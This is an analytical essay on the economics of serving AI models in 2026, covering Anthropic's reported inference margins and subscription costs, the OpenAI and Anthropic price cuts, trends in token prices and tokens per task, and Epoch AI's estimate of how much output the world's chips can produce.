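In 2023 SemiAnalysis believed that nearly every company serving Mixtral was losing money. Nishball and colleagues describe gross margins at AI developers through 2025 as "famously bad". They estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to more than 70% within a few months in 2026, while its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $44 billion. On those figures, revenue grew nearly fivefold while the cost of serving customers grew about 2.4-fold.

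This happened after Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds in November 2025. Nishball and colleagues think margins on Opus rose anyway, because better software and newer chips cut costs even faster. Customers also moved from the cheaper Sonnet models to Opus, so the average price per token went up.

Outsiders could check these estimates once Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 for its planned stock market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, and computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion. Most of the computing went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*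 (2026).

Commentators drew an inference gross margin of 85% from the filing, but they attribute the figure differently. 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese report on a SemiAnalysis discussion of the filing, presents it as SemiAnalysis's own measure. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* treats it as Anthropic's margin.

Either way, a margin of 85% fits the reported split, in which less than a third of the computing bill went to serving customers. A third of the bill is about $3 billion, or 18% of revenue, so the margin would be above 82%. At 85%, serving customers would cost $2.4 billion. Including computing for research and training, the first-half margin was 45%. The SemiAnalysis analysts also mentioned a "compute margin" of 41%, which is close enough to suggest that it includes research too.

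Efficiency improved. 许 reports from the filing that second-quarter revenue rose nearly 15-fold from a year earlier, while spending on computing and infrastructure rose fourfold. SemiAnalysis added that each megawatt used for inference now brought in more than $60 million a year, up from about $16 million.

### Subscriptions

The average covers both customers who pay by the token and subscribers, who pay a fixed monthly fee to use Claude up to a limit. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, estimated that subscriptions bring in 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up over 40% of its inference computing. At 40%, a unit of computing would earn six times as much revenue from other customers as from subscribers.

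Anthropic gives subscribers meters showing what percentage of their five-hour and seven-day allowances they have used, but does not state the limits in tokens. Megalaa and colleagues repeatedly sent requests made up almost entirely of one type of token and recorded how far the meter moved. They used the results to calculate how many tokens of each type a plan allows and what the same usage would cost at list prices. SemiAnalysis had reported in June that a subscriber on a $200 Claude plan can use $8,000 worth of tokens.

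These tests show how much a subscriber can use, but the 40% also depends on how much subscribers actually use, which SemiAnalysis has to model. Its figures are at least consistent with each other. Megalaa and colleagues say subscriptions lower revenue per megawatt by about $36 million, which implies an average of about $72 million, in line with the "more than $60 million" from the discussion of the filing.

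Subscriptions may still be profitable. Suppose Anthropic has $100 of revenue and an overall margin of 85%, so serving customers costs $15. Subscribers would account for $6 of that cost and pay $10, a margin of 40%, and the margin on everyone else would be 90%. With an overall margin of 70%, subscribers would use $12 of computing and Anthropic would lose money on them. Anthropic would break even on subscribers at an overall margin of 75%. It would lose money on a subscriber who uses the full $8,000 even if computing costs a tenth of list price, because that is still $800, four times the fee.

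### What Anthropic pays for chips

Margins also depend on the price of computing, however efficient the software is. In May and June 2026 Anthropic paid a reduced introductory rate for a large data center owned by SpaceX. The newsletter Analytics Drift noted that the discount came in the same quarter as Anthropic's first operating profit, which the company had projected at $559 million. Sacra, a research firm, reports that the ratio of revenue to computing and infrastructure costs fell from 2.08 to 1.72 in the third quarter, and that Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of more expensive short-term computing.

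In July, SemiAnalysis had predicted in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) that Anthropic would make a profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million. Its adjusted operating profit, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable donations, was about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15%. The donations cost about $2 billion, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

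## The price cuts of 2026, the spread of AI and forecasts

In May 2026, Nishball and colleagues argued that competition would not take away the profits of the leading developers. They wrote that open-weight models were still noticeably worse at real office work, regardless of benchmark results, so a cheap one like Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, put very little pressure on the price of Anthropic's Opus. They also argued that no developer had enough chips to serve the whole market, so a lab with a first-rate model could charge for the value of the work instead of undercutting its rivals. In their view, AI agents had "permanently increased the market-clearing price per token", and they expected Anthropic's margins to keep growing as it sold more expensive models or raised the price of Opus.

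The price cuts began three months later. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) collects the figures below from the two companies' announcements. Prices are per million tokens. The last column gives the blended price for SemiAnalysis's pattern of use, with 300 input tokens for every output token and 90% of the input cached.

| Model | Date | New input | Cached input | Output | Blended price |
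|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | June 26 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6.00 | $0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 30 | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | $0.04 |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 | $1.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 21 | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 | $0.82 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 22 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $0.41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.32 |
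| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | $1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $0.64 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $2.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | $10.00 | $0.25 | $50.00 | $1.39 |

In about three months, the blended price of Luna, OpenAI's small model, fell by 90%, and that of the larger Sol fell by 69%. The price of Opus fell by 37%. The price of Fable, Anthropic's most expensive generally available model, fell by 33%, only because cached input became cheaper. Woolf puts the saving from cheaper cached input at 70 to 75% for coding agents, reasoning that cached input makes up 96 to 99% of their cost. That range is plausible as a share of tokens, but cached input made up only 44% of a Fable 5 bill at a 90% cache rate. Even at a 99% cache rate, the saving would be 59%.

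By November a closed model could cost less than an open-weight one. In *How much do tokens really cost?*, Wickham (2026) compared 21 hosts of Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model that he considers nearly as good as Opus 5.5. Moonshot and five other hosts charged $1.13 per million tokens at his mix of 20 input tokens per output token, with 95% of the input cached. The closed model GPT-6.1 Sol would cost $0.66 at that mix, less than all but three of the hosts charged for Kimi K3.

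### Cheaper serving or a price war

Both companies said they were passing on savings from more efficient models and software. Nolan (2026) reports in *What AI slowdown?* that Ara Kharazian, chief economist of the corporate spending platform Ramp, called the price cuts a price war that reduces the labs' ability to profit.

Efficiency alone can hardly explain the July cut to Luna. To keep the same percentage margin after an 80% price cut, OpenAI would need five times as many tokens from each dollar of computing. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports 20% lower serving costs and a gain of more than 15% in token-generation efficiency. If the two gains are separate, together they cut costs by about 30%. OpenAI also credits years of earlier improvements, but it already had those when it set the original price. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes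 that the cut came only three weeks after the launch. OpenAI therefore either had a wide margin at the original price or accepted a thin one when it cut the price.

OpenAI cut the price of its mid-range model, Terra, by only 20% that day and left Sol's price alone. That pattern suggests pressure at the cheap end of the market. Woolf notes that without its price cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Few American companies had switched. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp used open-source or Chinese models. But a competitor can hold prices down without winning many customers if switching is easy, and Woolf says it often takes changing one setting.

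The efficiency explanation is stronger for Opus 5.5, because Anthropic said the model needs less computing than Opus 5 and the price cut was smaller. Even so, Anthropic released it on the same day as GPT-6 Sol, so competition may also have influenced the price. Costs limit how far a company can cut prices, and competition affects how much of any saving it passes on to customers.

Company accounts don't yet show how much the cuts reduced margins. The detailed accounts in Anthropic's filing end in June, and Opus 5.5 was on sale for only nine days of the third quarter. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* estimates that typical work costs customers 40% less than on Opus 5. If all of Anthropic's revenue for the same work fell by 40% and its serving costs stayed the same, an inference margin of 85% would drop to 75%, and one of 70% to 50%. SemiAnalysis may therefore still be right that high margins would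 last, but its claim that the price of a token had risen for good looks much weaker.

Customers also resisted the most expensive models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that Fable 5, a month after release, accounted for 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on them, which implies that a Fable token cost about twice as much as Anthropic's other tokens. Ramp concluded that most businesses didn't find the extra performance worth the price.

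### What "falling prices" can mean

The price of a given level of capability has fallen fastest. Epoch AI measured this decline on six benchmarks, using data up to early 2025. For each benchmark score, it tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach that score and fitted a trend. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and correctly answered 33% of a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored higher at $0.12 per million tokens. The fitted trend for GPT-4's score was a 40-fold fall in price per year. Across all scores and benchmarks, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year.

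The steepest rates are based on little data. The 900-fold figure matches a series of only four models over seven months, from GPT-4o at $7.50 to Phi 4 at $0.12. Prices in that series fell about 62-fold, and extending the trend to a full year gives the 900-fold figure. Epoch AI itself doubts that the fastest declines will last.

The estimated rate of decline also depends on how the data are fitted. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fitted results from one coding benchmark in three ways and got halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months, equivalent to annual falls of about 31-fold, 360-fold and 3,200-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another study that measured the cost of getting a correct answer and found annual falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on a harder one.

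Shrinking margins may explain some of these declines. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* finds that prices fell much less for open-license models than for the market as a whole. Many companies can host the same open model, which keeps its price closer to cost.

In July 2026, OpenAI said that Luna matched the leading models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task. That is about a 17-fold fall in a year, toward the low end of Epoch AI's range, although OpenAI was making a claim about its own product.

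The price of the newest and best model shows no such trend. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026 at about double the price of GPT-5.4, according to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.5 as Agentic AI Race Turns Into a Weekly Sprint*. Its later flagship, GPT-6 Astra, cost $10 for input and $50 for output, so the input price roughly doubled again. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that prices halved every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but that flagship prices followed almost no trend. Developers keep introducing larger models, and they charge a premium for models that reason at length before answering.

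Total spending can rise while both kinds of price fall. If the price per token halves and usage grows tenfold, the bill grows fivefold. Woolf reproduces data from the software company Vercel in which the average cost per token in October was 43% of its April level, while total spending had increased.

Ramp's data are less encouraging for the developers. The average price businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in September, partly because prices were cut and partly because customers moved to cheaper models. Spending by the top 1% of firms, which account for most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, fell in August from about $8,000 to $7,200 per employee per month. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* warns that summer vacations may explain some of the drop, so it is too early to call it a trend.

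### Tokens per task

Price lists also don't show how many tokens a model needs to finish a task. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* notes that Opus 4.7 had the same prices as Opus 4.6 but cost 30 to 40% more per task.

OpenAI's comparisons between GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 show how large this effect can be. Sol's prices are exactly 60% lower for new input, cached input and output, so the mix of tokens makes no difference. Yet the savings per task vary widely in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026):

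| Test | Sol's cost per task compared with Opus 5 | Implied token use compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 60% lower | about the same |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 80% lower | about half |
| AutomationBench | 91% lower | less than a quarter |

OpenAI chose the tests and each model's effort setting. On AutomationBench, it compared Sol with Opus at maximum effort, which uses many tokens, so the 91% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use.

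### Who gains from cheaper AI

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of more efficient computing. The access effect is that more people can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that everyone's budget goes further, which lets the richest developers reach new capabilities first. If efficiency triples, a company with $1 million can do what used to cost $3 million and one with $1 billion can do what used to cost $3 billion, so the second company still has a thousand times as much computing.

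Their paper is about training, but the argument also applies to serving. Cheaper tokens let a small company run last year's best model, while a leading lab can use the same savings to run larger models or let them reason longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that even when a new capability at first needs a lot of computing for each answer, the cost of reaching a given level falls quickly, so only the earliest users pay the high price.

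Open-weight models spread capabilities further, because their developers can't control who runs them. Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Pilz and colleagues argue that the largest developers will usually discover a dangerous capability first, which gives governments some time to prepare before it becomes widely available. If dangerous capabilities spread as fast as general ones, governments could have about a year.

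The strongest open models still need expensive hardware. Wickham found that Kimi K3 requires at least eight of Nvidia's newest chips, in a server that costs about $550,000, so most users will rent access by the token. He estimated that a server running 75% of the time could produce a million tokens for $0.25, which would leave a host charging $1.13 ample room for profit. He calls the estimate crude, and it relies on a benchmark for the server's speed, but it suggests that the market for Kimi K3 is healthier than Mixtral's was in 2023.

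Low prices do not guarantee access. Anthropic listed Mythos 5 at the same price as Fable 5 but offered it only to selected customers. It also launched Opus 5.5 with stricter safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Chips also remain scarce. Memory prices had risen sixfold in the year to May 2026, and Nishball and colleagues expected demand for the most advanced chip factories to exceed capacity in the second half of the year. Older chips had become more expensive to rent even as tokens became cheaper.

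### How much work the world's chips can do

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy need an estimate of how much AI the available hardware can run. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* makes this estimate with the calculations used to estimate serving costs. It assumes that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, all run Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters.

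The calculation begins with one rack of 72 GB200 chips. Suppose the rack serves B users at once, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and a reply of 1,000. Reading the parameters and caches takes:

memory time for 1,000 tokens each = 868 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Reading the model's 500 gigabytes a thousand times takes 868 milliseconds, and each user's cache adds half a millisecond. Arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 users.

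Real systems are slower, so Epoch AI adjusted its model using 111 test runs from InferenceX. It concluded that chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowers the estimate from 640,000 to 400,000 output tokens per second per rack. The 1.9 million GB200 chips would fill about 26,400 racks and produce 10.6 billion tokens per second. Adding the 1.5 million GB300 chips brings the total to about 20 billion. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the total falls to 500 million.

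To estimate demand, Epoch AI looked at programmers, who are among the heaviest users of AI. About 14 million of them use it daily. If each used a million output tokens a day, roughly the average for Meta's employees, together they would need about 160 million tokens per second. Some Apple engineers reportedly have an allowance of $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If each of the 14 million programmers used that many, together they would need about 4 billion tokens per second.

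Epoch AI estimates that supply grows about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. If supply starts at 20 billion tokens per second and demand at 4 billion, demand catches up in about 18 months. If supply starts at 500 million instead, demand is already eight times supply.

Prompt length is the largest uncertainty in the result. The low estimate is probably too pessimistic for agents, because the model treats each request as a single exchange, while most of an agent's prompt comes from the cache. Epoch AI also doesn't know the size of the models in use today. If smaller models take over the work, the same chips can do more of it.

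Epoch AI predicted that a shortage would raise the price of the largest models and push ordinary users toward smaller ones. The predicted price increase has not happened for Opus or Sol, but Ramp's data fit the predicted shift in usage. Frontier models' share of business usage fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September.

### Old costs and extreme trends

A forecast that kept 2023 costs fixed would have been much too high. Serving 4 billion output tokens per second for a year would cost about $225 billion at the $1.78 per million tokens implied by SemiAnalysis's first ChatGPT estimate. It would cost about $20 billion at the 15.6 cents per million that DeepSeek V4, a far better model, cost on a GB300 in June 2026. SemiAnalysis acknowledged that its estimate of $36 billion a year to put ChatGPT in every Google search had the same weakness.

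Extending the steepest price decline is just as misleading. If the price of matching GPT-4o's performance had kept falling 900-fold a year from $0.12 per million tokens in December 2024, it would be about 15 cents per trillion tokens by December 2026. A chip that costs $2 an hour would have to produce nearly 4 billion tokens per second to cover its cost. That rate is within the range Epoch AI estimated for all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips combined, though running a much larger model.

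Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, forecasts a much slower decline. It expects the cost of running a trillion-parameter model to fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030, or by a factor of at least 1.6 a year. The forecast holds the model's size fixed, so it excludes savings from using smaller models that can do the same work.
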